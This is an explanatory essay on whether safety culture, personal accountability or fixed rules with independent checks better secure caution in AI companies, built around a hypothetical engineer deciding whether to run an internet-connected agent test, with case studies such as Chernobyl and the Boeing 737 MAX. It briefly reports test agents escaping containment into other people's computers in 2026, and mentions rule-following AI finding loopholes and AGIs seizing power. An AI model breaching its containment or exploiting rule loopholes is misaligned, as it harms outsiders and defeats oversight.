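# Does caution spread within organisations? Culture, accountability and rules as ways to get safety judgement from staff

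## What safety culture, accountability and safety rules mean at work

Organisations that do dangerous work have three main ways of getting their staff to be careful. They can build a safety culture, meaning shared habits and assumptions about how much safety matters and what people do about it. They can rely on accountability, where staff expect to have to justify their decisions to someone who can reward or penalise them. Or they can adopt a rule-based safety process, with steps, checklists, thresholds or approvals that apply whatever the person doing the work thinks of the risk. Most hazardous industries use all three. People who think about AI companies disagree over which deserves the most trust there.

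Suppose an engineer at an AI company wants to test an agent, a language model that works through a long task by itself with tools such as a web browser, and the test needs live internet access. She can start it tonight, or wait half a day for someone to check the containment, the barriers that keep the agent to the systems the test calls for. The wait is unnecessary if the barriers are sound, but if they have a hole and she starts tonight, the agent may get into other people's computers, as agents under test did more than once in 2026.

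She might wait because of culture, if nobody on her team would start such a test unchecked and she would feel odd being the one who did. She might wait because of accountability, if she knows she will have to explain to her manager whatever the agent does. Or the company may have a rule that no agent goes online without a signed check, whatever she thinks of the risk. Software may even enforce the rule by blocking the network connection until a reviewer approves it. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies to AI the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats all of these as technical, organisational or cultural constraints on one system.

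### Two ways to get it wrong

The engineer can take too little care and start a test whose containment leaks, or take more care than the situation calls for and hold up a harmless test for half a day. Both errors harm the organisation. The first can be ruinous, and much of the damage may fall on outsiders. The second does little harm each time, but the delays add up in a company that runs hundreds of tests, and reviewers who spend their days on harmless tests have less time for the dangerous one.

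The organisation wants selective caution, meaning care in proportion to the risk. This is hard because the engineer doesn't know tonight whether her test is dangerous. She may not know tomorrow either, because a night without incident could mean that the containment was sound or that it had a hole the agent never tried.

### Where the term "safety culture" comes from

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) coined the term "safety culture" in 1986, in its first report on the Chernobyl accident of that April. INSAG is a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

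The reactor exploded during a test that was planned for a thermal power of 700 megawatts. The operators could not get the reactor back up to that level and went ahead at 200. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), INSAG's second look at the evidence, the staff "did not stop and think" but changed the test conditions on the spot. INSAG thought that when a procedure turns out not to work, the test should stop while people evaluate any change through a process planned beforehand.

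The Soviet account of 1986 more or less blamed the Chernobyl accident on careless operators. By 1992 INSAG had moved some of the blame to the designers and regulators, concluding that safety culture had been deficient among them as well as at the plant. Several of the operators' alleged violations had broken no rule in force at the time. Because of a design fault, inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down could at first increase the reaction. Engineers had discovered this at another plant, Ignalina, in 1983. The chief engineering organisation told the other plants that it intended to restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but it never did so and apparently forgot the matter.

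INSAG's findings give some support to both sides of the present dispute. It blamed culture, but it also judged that independent, formal approval of changes to design and procedures would have done much to prevent the accident. It added that Soviet regulations had contained many sound requirements that nobody enforced.

The first report did not define the new term, but INSAG did so in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). It defined safety culture as the set of characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals which ensures that safety issues at nuclear plants get, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". The last phrase comes close to selective caution, since it ties attention to how much an issue matters. Even at nuclear plants, INSAG wanted caution to have limits. It asked regulators to avoid requirements so prescriptive that they set undue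 constraints, and not to stifle innovation by insisting on approaches used in the past.

INSAG divided safety culture into a framework that managers must provide and the response of staff to it. Before any task that bears on safety, a worker with the right attitude asks herself, among other things, whether she understands the task, whether the circumstances are unusual, what could go wrong and what would follow if it did. The answers come almost automatically on routine work, but novel work takes more deliberate thought, and INSAG expected written procedures for new tasks with serious safety content. So in a good safety culture, as INSAG understood it, the engineer with her unusual test would both think and follow a rule. INSAG's list of what careful individuals do includes complying with procedures and avoiding shortcuts, but it held that good practices are not enough if people apply them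 mechanically.

The idea has since spread well beyond nuclear reactors. ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), a glossary entry from the radiation protection field, gives the IAEA's 2016 wording, which drops the mention of nuclear plants and covers protection and safety in general. In *What is safety culture?*, Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, finds no universal definition. The versions it lists include one that business people tend to use: "The way we do things around here".

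### Measuring it: safety climate

INSAG foresaw that almost any manager, given a description of a good safety culture, would say the company already had one. Researchers therefore survey staff about how far safety is really put first where they work. What staff report is called safety climate, and it is the usual measure of safety culture. Judge, Mosher and Simpson, in *Use of Exploratory Factor Analysis to Identify Factors Influencing Safety Climate*, trace the first formal definition of safety climate to the Israeli psychologist Dov Zohar's 1980 study of 20 factories.

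Griffin and Curcuruto (2016), in *Safety Climate in Organizations*, describe culture as the underlying assumptions and values that guide behaviour, many of them implicit, and climate as the perceptions that people share and can report. A survey records those perceptions at one point in time. Griffin and Curcuruto warn that researchers often conflate the two, and that many studies of "safety culture" actually measure climate. The questionnaires also vary widely, and earlier reviewers had counted more than fifty variables or themes in them. Findings about "culture" from different industries may therefore be based on different questions.

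The better surveys ask about conflicts between safety and speed, because those conflicts reveal the real priority. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, argue that workers judge a company's priorities by what their managers do rather than by its declared policy. If a supervisor consistently tells workers to skip certain safety procedures when production falls behind schedule, they conclude that the company rewards speed over safety. Supervisors have some freedom in how they apply company policy, so climates can differ between groups in the same firm. In Zohar and Luria's data, the climate of the whole organisation affected safe behaviour only through the climate of the work group. For the engineer, this suggests that what her team leader said the last time a check delayed a deadline matters more than the safety statement on the company's website.

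A survey of this kind can find that a team is careful without showing how it got that way. Caution spreads when one person becomes more careful because colleagues are. A manager who hires careful people into the same team would get a similar survey result without any spread. The opposite process is called normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept warning signs or shortcuts as normal because nothing bad has happened yet. If the engineer skips the check tonight and the agent causes no problems, her colleagues have one more reason to think the check is unnecessary.

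### Answering for the result

Accountability comes in two main forms. Under outcome accountability, people judge the engineer by how her decision turned out, so an unchecked test that ends without incident does not count against her. Under process accountability, they judge how she made the decision, and she is at fault for skipping the check even if the agent did nothing wrong. Many organisations mix the two. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, which deals with intelligence agencies, the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers caution that accountability is "no panacea" and point to a large body of experiments and field studies on how its different types affect judgement.

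Skin in the game is a stronger demand, which means bearing a share of the harm one's own decisions may cause. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, hold that anyone whose actions might hurt others should have it. Their favourite example is the law of Hammurabi, under which a builder whose house collapsed and killed the owner was put to death. The builder always knows more about the foundations than the client or the inspector does, so without a stake he can cut corners where nobody will look. They contrast him with the modern manager who collects a bonus for a good year but pays nothing back after a bad one, and so gains by taking risks that rarely show.

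Taleb and Sandis also expect skin in the game to remove people who handle risk badly. For example, a bad driver shares the danger on the road and eventually stops driving. They count lost reputation as skin in the game, as long as the person cannot shift the blame. They call their rule necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

Like the builder, the engineer knows more about her test than any reviewer will, but she has much less to lose than he does. If the agent damages a hospital's computers, she may lose her standing or her job, and the hospital and its patients bear the rest. She can be fully accountable, in the sense of having to explain herself, and still have very little skin in the game.

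Penalties also lead people to hide their mistakes. Just culture is meant to prevent this by letting staff report honest mistakes without punishment, while still penalising reckless acts. The 1991 IAEA report contains the idea, though not the name. INSAG wanted managers to treat errors mainly as experience to learn from and to reserve discipline for gross negligence or repeated failings, and it warned against sanctions that encourage concealment. Rewarding people for being accident-free can also lead them to stop reporting accidents, as Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, noted at a 2024 workshop on AI risk recorded in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025).

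Stop-work authority is the right of any employee to halt work they think is unsafe. It would let a junior colleague who notices the engineer's test running at midnight shut it down without asking anyone, but he might not do it. At the same workshop, Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School said that people keep quiet about safety because of oppressive hierarchies, fear of seeming incompetent, and fear of coming across as negative.

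### Rules, checks and who decides in an AI company

A rule that only requires a check leaves open who does it. An independent check is done by people who do not answer to those who want the product shipped. If the engineer asks a teammate to review the containment as a favour, she has followed the rule, but the check is not independent, because the teammate has the same boss and deadline as she does.

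Other rules are thresholds. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose pairing them. If a model reaches a given score on, for example, a set of hacking tasks, its safeguards must meet a matching standard before work continues. The company sets both thresholds before anyone is waiting for a particular result.

People at several levels of an AI company make safety decisions, though the details vary between firms. Researchers and engineers make small ones every day, such as what access to give an agent, whether to stop a run that looks odd, and whether to spend an hour on a strange log entry. Safety teams test models, set containment standards and review plans. Executives, who report to the board, decide whether to release a model. Campos and colleagues propose clarifying these duties by naming a "risk owner" for each risk, giving the board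 oversight of how senior managers handle risk, and adding an audit function that is independent of pressure from colleagues and can challenge decisions.

Their proposal also shows how much is left to the companies. The American aviation regulator sets the tolerable rate of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues found in early 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set a comparable limit for itself. Developers set limits implicitly through the safeguards they chose, and engineers make some of those choices.

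### Where the two camps part

The debate is about what will reliably stop her from starting the test when she has good reason to doubt the containment. Nobody in it thinks she should go ahead. Evidence can help with several questions. Does caution spread, so that a hasty engineer who joins a careful team becomes careful, or does haste spread more easily? If she knows she will answer for the result, does she put her care where the danger is, or where her manager is likely to look? Can a company design pay, promotion and duties so that she doesn't lose more by waiting than the wait is worth? When does a fixed rule do better than her judgement, given that a rule will sometimes hold up a harmless test and sometimes fail to cover a danger its writers never imagined? AI companies may also lack the conditions that made the answers true in hospitals and cockpits.

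## The case for shared culture and personal responsibility

Some people who think about AI companies would rather rely on the engineer and her team than on a rule. No single author makes their whole case, but several have each made part of it. Put together, it has four premises:

1. People copy the care their colleagues take.
2. People who bear the consequences of a decision give those consequences weight.
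3. The people closest to the work know best where the danger lies.
4. Uniform rules cost time on every task and teach people to ignore them.

The conclusion is that culture and ownership give a company more safety per hour of delay than rules do. Ownership means that a particular person is responsible for how a piece of work turns out.

An invented example shows how the premises fit together. Suppose a company runs 200 agent tests a month and the containment leaks in ten of them. A rule that holds every test for half a day for review adds 100 days of waiting. The reviewers see mostly harmless tests, grow careless and catch eight leaks. Now suppose the company drops the rule, and its engineers, who care about safety and know their own tests, request a review only when they have doubts. They send in 40 tests, which adds 20 days of waiting. If those 40 include nine of the leaks, and reviewers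 with less to read catch all nine, the company catches one more leak with 80 fewer days of waiting.

The result depends heavily on how alert the reviewers stay. If they catch all ten leaks across all 200 tests, culture still gives more safety per hour, but it lets through one leak a month that the rule would have stopped. That may be a good tradeoff if a leak takes a day to clean up, but a terrible one if it can ruin the company or harm thousands of outsiders.

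### Copying careful colleagues

The careers charity 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone worried about AI should take a job that makes AI more capable, and its *Anonymous advice* prints the eleven replies. Expert 8 thought that much of the benefit of AI safety researchers comes from their influence on norms and organisations rather than from their research. People outside the safety teams will have to absorb and apply whatever those teams discover, so it helps to have careful people among them. Expert 10 called employees part of an organisation's "conscience", but advised them to spend at least 95% of their working time doing their jobs well, because criticism is more powerful when it comes from a high performer.

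Culture affects safety indirectly, by influencing whether the engineer asks for a check, how closely the reviewer reads her plan, and whether anyone reports a near miss. A poor culture can therefore weaken every other safeguard at once, which is why some AI safety researchers count culture among the strongest causes of safety. Leveson, the safety engineer, calls it the most important contributing factor to fix if we want to prevent accidents. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, blamed the company's culture when he resigned in 2026, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

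Any indirect effect of culture on safety is hard to test. Researchers can't randomly assign cultures to AI companies and compare how many catastrophes follow, so supporters of the view rely on what seems to have worked in other dangerous industries.

Two respondents in the same survey warned that copying can also make people less cautious. In Expert 1's experience, people at companies that build advanced AI tend to come to believe that making it safe will be fairly easy, and Expert 1 guessed that wishful thinking and social conformity explain much of this. Expert 4 imagined someone who joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, makes friends there, and ends up thinking the risk is overblown without hearing an argument that would have persuaded them at the start. These are the opinions of a few anonymous people, and field studies of imitation are a better guide to how often copying makes people more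 or less cautious. But if Experts 1 and 4 are right, a careful newcomer's views may change more than the team's.

### Bearing the consequences

Taleb and Sandis give the general argument for the second premise. They express their complaint about managers' bonuses as a small mathematical model. In each period, someone receives a fixed share of any profit above a hurdle, but the payments stop if his results fall below some minimum. When others judge him only by past performance, he does best by making bets that usually bring a gain and very rarely bring an enormous loss.

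A hypothetical example shows how strong the temptation is. A trader who keeps 10% of each year's profit can earn his clients a steady £1 million a year and collect £2 million over twenty years. Or he can choose a strategy that earns them £2 million a year for nineteen years, which makes him look like a better trader, and then loses £60 million in the twentieth. He collects £3.8 million before losing his job, while his clients lose £22 million overall, not counting what they paid him.

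An engineer who skips containment checks builds up the same kind of record, with early results month after month until an agent gets out.

Under Taleb and Sandis's rule, cooks should taste their own food and helicopter mechanics should be ready to take random flights on the machines they maintain. A mechanic who doesn't know which helicopter he'll fly in has a reason to repair all of them properly. The rule has sensible exceptions. For example, the maker of a cancer drug need not take it unless he is ill. Taleb and Sandis also like that the rule needs no regulator, because customers can refuse to buy from anyone who won't use the product.

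Exposure quickly deters people who would knowingly push risk onto others. It works much more slowly on people who misjudge risk in good faith, because they drop out only after they have failed. This delay is tolerable on the roads, where most bad drivers have small crashes before large ones, but less so if an engineer's first serious mistake could be a disaster.

Shame links this premise to culture. Taleb and Sandis argue that people who make decisions in small, local settings feel ashamed when their mistakes hurt others, but that the source of an error is harder to see in large, centralised systems. "Spreadsheets do not make people feel shame," they write. In a team of eight, everyone would know whose AI agent had escaped. This gives an AI company a reason to keep teams small and record who made each decision, although shame is probably weaker when the victims are strangers on another continent.

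Taleb and Sandis admit that exposure can backfire. Some overconfident chief executives invest heavily in their own companies and take more risk as a result. Where nobody can enforce exposure, Taleb and Sandis would change the system so that errors do less damage. For the engineer, that could mean testing the agent on a copy of the internet instead of the real one.

### Knowledge close to the work

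The third premise draws on research into high-reliability organisations, which run complex and dangerous systems with remarkably few serious accidents. The standard examples are nuclear power stations, air traffic control and aircraft carriers. The organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe five principles that such organisations follow:

- Preoccupation with failure. Staff study near misses and treat them as a sign that something is wrong, rather than as proof that the safeguards worked.
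- Reluctance to simplify. They distrust labels that make a problem sound familiar. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, people at NASA played down the damage to it as a maintenance matter.
- Sensitivity to operations. They attend to what is happening now. The crew on a carrier's deck watch the aircraft and leave the strategy to others.
- Commitment to resilience. They train widely and keep some people and equipment free, so that they can recover from surprises.
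- Deference to expertise. The decision goes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever that person's rank.

The principle of deference to expertise supports the premise most directly. If an agent starts behaving oddly at midnight, the junior engineer who wrote its tools may understand the problem better than the head of research, and a high-reliability organisation would let her decide. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, add that maintenance work often produces weak signals of growing risk. Organisations that focus mainly on new features tend to miss these signals.

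But deference to expertise sometimes requires people to let others make decisions about their work. Weick and Sutcliffe count credibility, trust and attentiveness as part of expertise, along with knowledge, and say that experts should hand over authority when they reach the limits of what they know. An engineer who understands her agent but not the company's network should therefore let a network specialist judge the agent's containment. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) compares deference to expertise with bringing in external experts for critique. According to Kroll and colleagues, high-reliability organisations spread responsibility for safety widely while making clear who is accountable for each decision.

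People also can't see every risk from within their own work. Kroll and colleagues stress that accidents can happen even when every component works as intended, because the components can interact in dangerous ways. The engineer may understand her test fully but not know that another team opened a connection to the same machine this morning. High-reliability organisations partly address this by giving people overlapping duties so that they check each other's work. These checks also take time, and they make such organisations a less simple model for letting people get on with their own work than the premise suggests.

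### How rules lose their force

The fourth premise is that uniform rules cause delay and also make people less attentive to danger. Some people who have worked in biological laboratories describe rules much stricter than the hazard seems to require, such as having to wash their hands for fifteen minutes after getting something on them. The workers usually have a good idea of what they are handling, so they conclude that management wrote the rule to protect itself, and they may start to treat the important rules the same way. The evidence is anecdotal, but people often react similarly to compulsory training courses.

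People can satisfy the wording of a rule without accepting its purpose. Some car makers cheated on emissions tests, and auditors have passed the accounts of fraudulent companies. Supporters of shared culture therefore argue that staff must accept the purpose of a safety process, or they will game its wording.

Kroll and colleagues make a similar point about the documents that AI developers write to describe their data and models. These can help people notice and discuss risks, but they can also become what Michael Power called "expensive but meaningless rituals". A large amount of irrelevant paperwork may be worse than none, because readers can miss the risks described in it. Organised disagreement can also become a ritual. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a team member played devil's advocate, which had limited effect when the dissent wasn't authentic or the others saw it as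 a procedural exercise.

The argument is that most rules depend on culture to work, not that rules are useless. When people care about safety, audits and standards help them act on it, and a checklist may help a careful engineer at the end of a long day. The argument is much weaker against rules that software enforces, because a blocked network connection stays blocked whatever the engineer thinks of the rule.

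### What the view concedes

Supporters of shared culture expect it to take years to build, and some think it has to be among a company's top three priorities, because a company with ten top priorities in effect has none. The work also needs someone in charge who has the clear backing of the chief executive. Genesis Health System, a hospital group in Iowa, reported a fall in serious safety events after about eight years of changes to its management and culture, though it was vague about what it had counted. A founder who accepts this argument should keep the company small until its culture is sound, which is hard in an industry growing as fast as AI.

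Safety may need to rank higher than third among an organisation's priorities. If managers tell staff both to ship quickly and to be careful, staff can use either instruction as an excuse for neglecting the other. One answer is that a few leaders can pursue several aims at once if they give staff a single top priority.

Published plans suggest that most AI companies have made little progress on risk culture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies and gave eight of them 10% or less for risk culture. The grades measure what companies commit to on paper, and a company may well be more careful in practice.

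Kroll and colleagues, who are sympathetic to safety culture, warn that managers cannot install it like an operating system. Culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to override a senior one. But whether the override holds depends on the organisation having already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. If it hasn't, people will have the same argument each time, usually close to a deadline.

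Their main example of success comes from software. Site reliability engineers keep large internet services running, and their central tool is the error budget, an amount of failure that the company agrees in advance to tolerate. When a service exceeds it, the team delays new features. Leaders can usually overrule the delay, but the engineers' culture makes this deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards. Kroll and colleagues credit the budget's success to leaders who committed beforehand to a reputation for reliability. Many engineers admire this culture, which is built around a fixed threshold.

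### What would have to be true

Colleagues copying each other makes a company safer only if caution spreads at least as readily as haste. Careful people need enough standing for others to imitate them, and their care has to be visible, because nobody can copy an engineer who checks her containment without mentioning it. The team also has to agree roughly on what the dangers are, and people in AI often do not.

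Personal consequences improve a decision only if the harm can be traced to the person who made it, soon enough to matter to her. She must also have had the power to prevent it. After an Uber test car killed someone in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim. Kroll and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame in this way. Blaming someone with so little control does not make the next car safer. Fear of the consequences must also make people look for problems rather than hide them.

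Local knowledge helps if staff can see the danger from where they work and if their judgement does not weaken over time. The second condition is doubtful, given accounts of workers in a high-containment laboratory putting off repairs to their own protective suits. Staff also need the authority to act on what they know. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly about launching in the cold, but NASA launched anyway.

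The complaint about uniform rules is strongest where a rule covers a lot of harmless work and staff can get round it. A rule that covers only tests with live internet access would take much less time than one that covers every test. Even where a rule is wasteful, dropping it makes sense only if staff judgement is good enough on the rare occasions that matter, including late at night before a launch. In the invented company, the engineers chose 40 tests for review and missed one leak among the other 160. The case for culture requires that both the company and the people outside it can survive that leak.

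## The case for rules and independent checks

People who trust rules more than culture begin with that missed leak. In the invented company, the engineers chose which 40 tests to send for review, and they were assumed to choose equally well all year. Suppose that at the end of one month there is a product launch, and the engineers, who are tired and whose managers want results, send in only 15 tests, which include four of the ten leaks. Even if the reviewers catch all four, six get through. Under the rule that holds every test, the reviewers still see all ten and, at their usual rate, catch eight. The rule therefore prevents more harm in a busy month, although it wastes more time than selective review when work is quiet.

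This view often lumps together fixed rules, independent reviewers and outside law, meaning duties that a government imposes and can punish a company for neglecting. Each can exist without the others. A company can require a safety sign-off but let the engineer's teammate give it. It can hire an independent reviewer but give them no power to stop anything. A law can require both the sign-off and an independent reviewer but still let the company choose the reviewer.

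### Deciding before the deadline

At ten in the evening, the engineer knows her test best, but she also gains the most from starting it. Even without being reckless, she can make the wrong decision by reading an ambiguous sign as a good one when everyone around her hopes it is. If the company wrote its rule months ago, the people who wrote it didn't face this pressure, because they weren't waiting for tonight's result.

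The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which controls the quality of work on submarine hulls, is an encouraging example. According to Kroll and colleagues, the Navy has lost only one submarine covered by the programme in an accident, the USS Scorpion. The Navy had cut safety-critical work from the Scorpion's overhaul under pressure to return it to Cold War service sooner. Submarines may have become safer for other reasons too.

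Supporters of culture reply that somebody can always change a rule, and that this person feels the pressure too. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its model, which it could do because the staff who ran the test could also alter it. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

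A written rule at least makes giving in harder to hide. An engineer can talk herself out of a doubt in a minute without anyone knowing, whereas a manager who wants to suspend a rule usually has to tell people and leave a record. The error budget works this way. Its inventors claimed it "removes the politics" from arguments between reliability engineers and product developers. Kroll and colleagues think it only moves the politics elsewhere and makes them formal.

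### What outsiders can check

People who might suffer from a leak have their own reason to prefer rules. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* gives the example of a terrorist who uses an AI system to develop a biological weapon, where society bears the harm and the developer does not. Outsiders who would bear such harm may want proof that the company is careful.

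An auditor can ask for the signed checks on last month's 200 tests and compare them with the network logs. If 12 tests went online without a signature, the company broke its rule, even if its staff believe they are careful. An auditor assessing culture has no equally definite records to ask for. He can survey the staff, but they may give the answers they think their employer wants.

A signature proves only that someone signed. Kroll and colleagues point out that developers have many competing standards for documenting AI systems, but that little research has examined whether the documents improve safety. They also ask what use an audit is if leaders routinely release products that fail it. In that case, the audit may be useful mainly as evidence for a whistleblower. An auditor can also confirm that a company met every requirement even though the requirements missed the danger.

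### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data, and the pilots could not overcome it.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, trace the design to competition with Airbus. Boeing modified its existing 737 because this was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft and would spare airlines the cost of simulator training for pilots. MCAS was at first a minor system for rare situations. Boeing later gave it more authority over the aircraft and let it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable as it went.

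The fullest official account is the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. They blamed the 737 MAX crashes on faulty technical assumptions, secretive management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They also found that Boeing had made extensive efforts to cut costs and avoid slowing the production line, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020).

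Boeing and the FAA had plenty of fixed rules, and both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification complied with them. The House committee took the two crashes of "a compliant airplane" as evidence that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. The Transportation Department's inspector general likewise found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in an existing model, and the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

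Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, which left fewer independent reviewers. According to Business Jet Traveler's report on the committee's findings, one of these employees raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, including about MCAS activating repeatedly, but did not pass them on to the FAA. The design changes that followed were inadequate. The committee's chair, quoted by CBS News, said Boeing staff had agreed at an internal meeting in 2013 never to talk about MCAS outside the company.

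The FAA had legal authority over Boeing and its own experts. But the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) reported that several FAA officials had documented FAA managers overruling those experts at Boeing's request. Even when the FAA retested the aircraft after the crashes, Boeing inappropriately influenced simulator tests of pilots' reaction times, according to Senate Commerce Committee staff.

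Good Morning America reported that one FAA risk analysis showed the potential for more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's life of about 45 years if nobody changed MCAS. Such an estimate protects passengers only if someone has decided beforehand what must happen when it is too high.

The FAA responded to the House report by saying its processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. It also accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. But in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes*, the inspector general doubted whether the FAA's oversight of Boeing's delegated reviewers could identify serious dangers in future.

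Both sides can cite this case, but it gives little support to relying on staff judgement instead of rules. Some people at Boeing and the FAA judged the danger well but lacked the independence and power to get their judgement acted on, and they lost the argument or kept their worries inside the company. Supporters of culture can still point out that people followed the rules and that the House committee ended by calling for a change of culture.

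### Separate authority to stop

Barkett and colleagues think organisations often fail in this way. They identify four mechanisms behind normalisation of deviance:

- Production pressure turns safety work into an obstacle, until those who urge caution have to prove that there is a danger.
- Earlier successes give false assurance, because people treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
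- Divided work and layers of management keep information about danger from the people who could act on it. Sociologists call this structural secrecy.
- Oversight loses its independence as regulators and companies grow used to cooperating.

Their main example of lost oversight is the 737 MAX, and they use the space shuttle Challenger disaster to illustrate pressure and false assurance. They illustrate structural secrecy with the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators had handled minor faults for years through informal workarounds. In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open and the instruments gave confusing, partly contradictory readings. The operators' training had not prepared them for that combination of faults, and part of the reactor core melted.

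This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. At NASA and Boeing, people raised concerns through the proper channels, and managers followed procedure when they overruled them. Barkett and colleagues therefore think that new rules, compliance requirements or accountability mechanisms are "unlikely to be sufficient on their own". They argue that in all three cases, the people responsible for safety had lost practical independence from production. For example, NASA's safety engineers reported to the same chain of managers who were under pressure to launch.

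Barkett and colleagues propose a safety organisation that reports separately and can delay or halt a release. Managers who want to ship could not overrule it. They also want companies to answer safety objections in writing and report safety findings to outsiders. A system should advance to each new stage of release only when there is positive evidence that this is safe. If a release instead goes ahead unless someone proves it dangerous, the burden of proof falls on the doubter.

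The evidence for this remedy is limited. Barkett and colleagues chose three well-documented disasters, and they acknowledge that these show how organisations drift towards failure but not how often drift ends in disaster. They do not compare those organisations with similar ones that avoided disaster, or test whether separate safety departments do better. They also concede that what they see in AI companies could be a sign of either learning or drift, and that people in AI safety are more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing were.

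Supporters of culture can object that a separate reviewer knows less about the work. Barkett and colleagues partly agree, since they think expertise in evaluating advanced AI builds up mainly where the AI is developed. A company may therefore have to choose between a reviewer who understands the agent and one who has no stake in its release. It could also have the engineer explain the test to an independent reviewer, who then decides. This takes more time, but the reviewer can use the engineer's knowledge without sharing the temptation to approve the release.

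### What culture can do without being installed

A manager can write a rule and have software block unchecked connections within days, but she cannot make her staff care about safety that quickly. Kroll and colleagues describe culture as a product of an organisation's history and distribution of power. Culture affects which safety measures people think of and which they regard as legitimate, but staff still have to carry the measures out. In a good culture, an engineer can report a risk, question her colleagues' assumptions, and refuse to proceed. Team training can help by teaching people to speak up regardless of rank and to build a shared understanding of the situation.

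Her refusal may still change nothing. Kroll and colleagues warn that a critic who lacks independence, information, influence over decisions or protection from retaliation may give only the appearance of scrutiny.

Independence is hard to establish too. A company can move a reviewer to another department, but he may still have lunch with the product team and hope to join it one day. According to Barkett and colleagues, decades of mostly successful cooperation between Boeing and the FAA had let trust replace verification. A reviewer's independence needs continual upkeep, much as supporters of culture say culture does.

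### Lessons from high-reliability engineering

Steven Byrnes researches the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he asks how far strict engineering practice could help. He spent about six years as a physicist at a firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for a probe that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. He says he isn't really an expert on such projects but saw how the teams worked.

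The engineers knew exactly what their device had to do and in what conditions. They understood it well enough to predict its performance from the properties of its parts. They collected a lot of test data to compare with those predictions, because a device can pass a test for reasons nobody understands. They also combined rules with culture, using somewhat onerous systems of box-checking that relied on competent people who cared about getting things right "even when nobody is watching".

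Byrnes thinks the practice fails to carry over because of the first requirement. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI had called for AI researchers to write a detailed specification, perhaps hundreds of pages long, of how a system should behave. Byrnes imagines an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody in 1994 could have specified how Amazon should run a cloud computing business, because nobody had invented the business yet. He argues that a long list of prohibitions wouldn't help either, because a system that follows only the letter of the list will find loopholes, and one that reliably follows the spirit would need only a single line telling it not to do bad things.

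Yet he calls these practices "the bare minimum" for getting something to work the first time in a very new situation. Engineers could not test the probe's sensor in the sun's atmosphere before sending it there, and he thinks people will likewise be unable to safely test how AGIs behave once they can seize power permanently. He doesn't know how to meet the standard, and he believes AI companies lack the ability, culture and time to meet it, and mostly lack even the desire to try.

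One reader of the post objected that engineers could still make AI highly reliable at narrow tasks. Byrnes compared this to a car that works on a dry indoor track and then has to drive fast in cold rain. Success in familiar conditions doesn't address his concern about unfamiliar ones.

The difficulty of specifying everything an agent should do is a much weaker objection to rules for staff. A company can require a check before an agent goes online without specifying everything the agent should do. Another reader suggested using Leveson's methods to specify the outcomes to avoid and the situations that make them possible. If lightning must never strike a device, engineers can design the system so that the device is never outside in a thunderstorm. A containment rule works the same way. It becomes much less useful if the company's business depends on letting the agent act freely in the world,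 because then the check has to cover the agent's judgement as well as its network connection.

### Whether it takes a law

Some people doubt that companies will write their own rules and hire their own reviewers unless a government makes them. Raymond Arnold's *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* (2023) calls on AI companies to build a careful culture themselves. One reader replied that external force, and probably only external force, creates such cultures, because companies fear fines and public embarrassment. This reader expected to be able to name the regulations that applied to any company with highly developed risk management. The reader allowed for exceptions but thought the pattern held for most high-reliability organisations, for biomedical research and for banking in most large economies outside the United States.

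Executives seem tempted to relax without regulation. Fortune (2025) warned companies facing American deregulation about leaders' "understandable tendency" to assume that they can spend less on managing risks where no compliance requirement exists, though this is a business magazine's advice, not a measurement. The pattern the reader described could also arise because dangerous industries attract both regulators and careful managers. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to see whether a company's safety practices change when regulation arrives or disappears.

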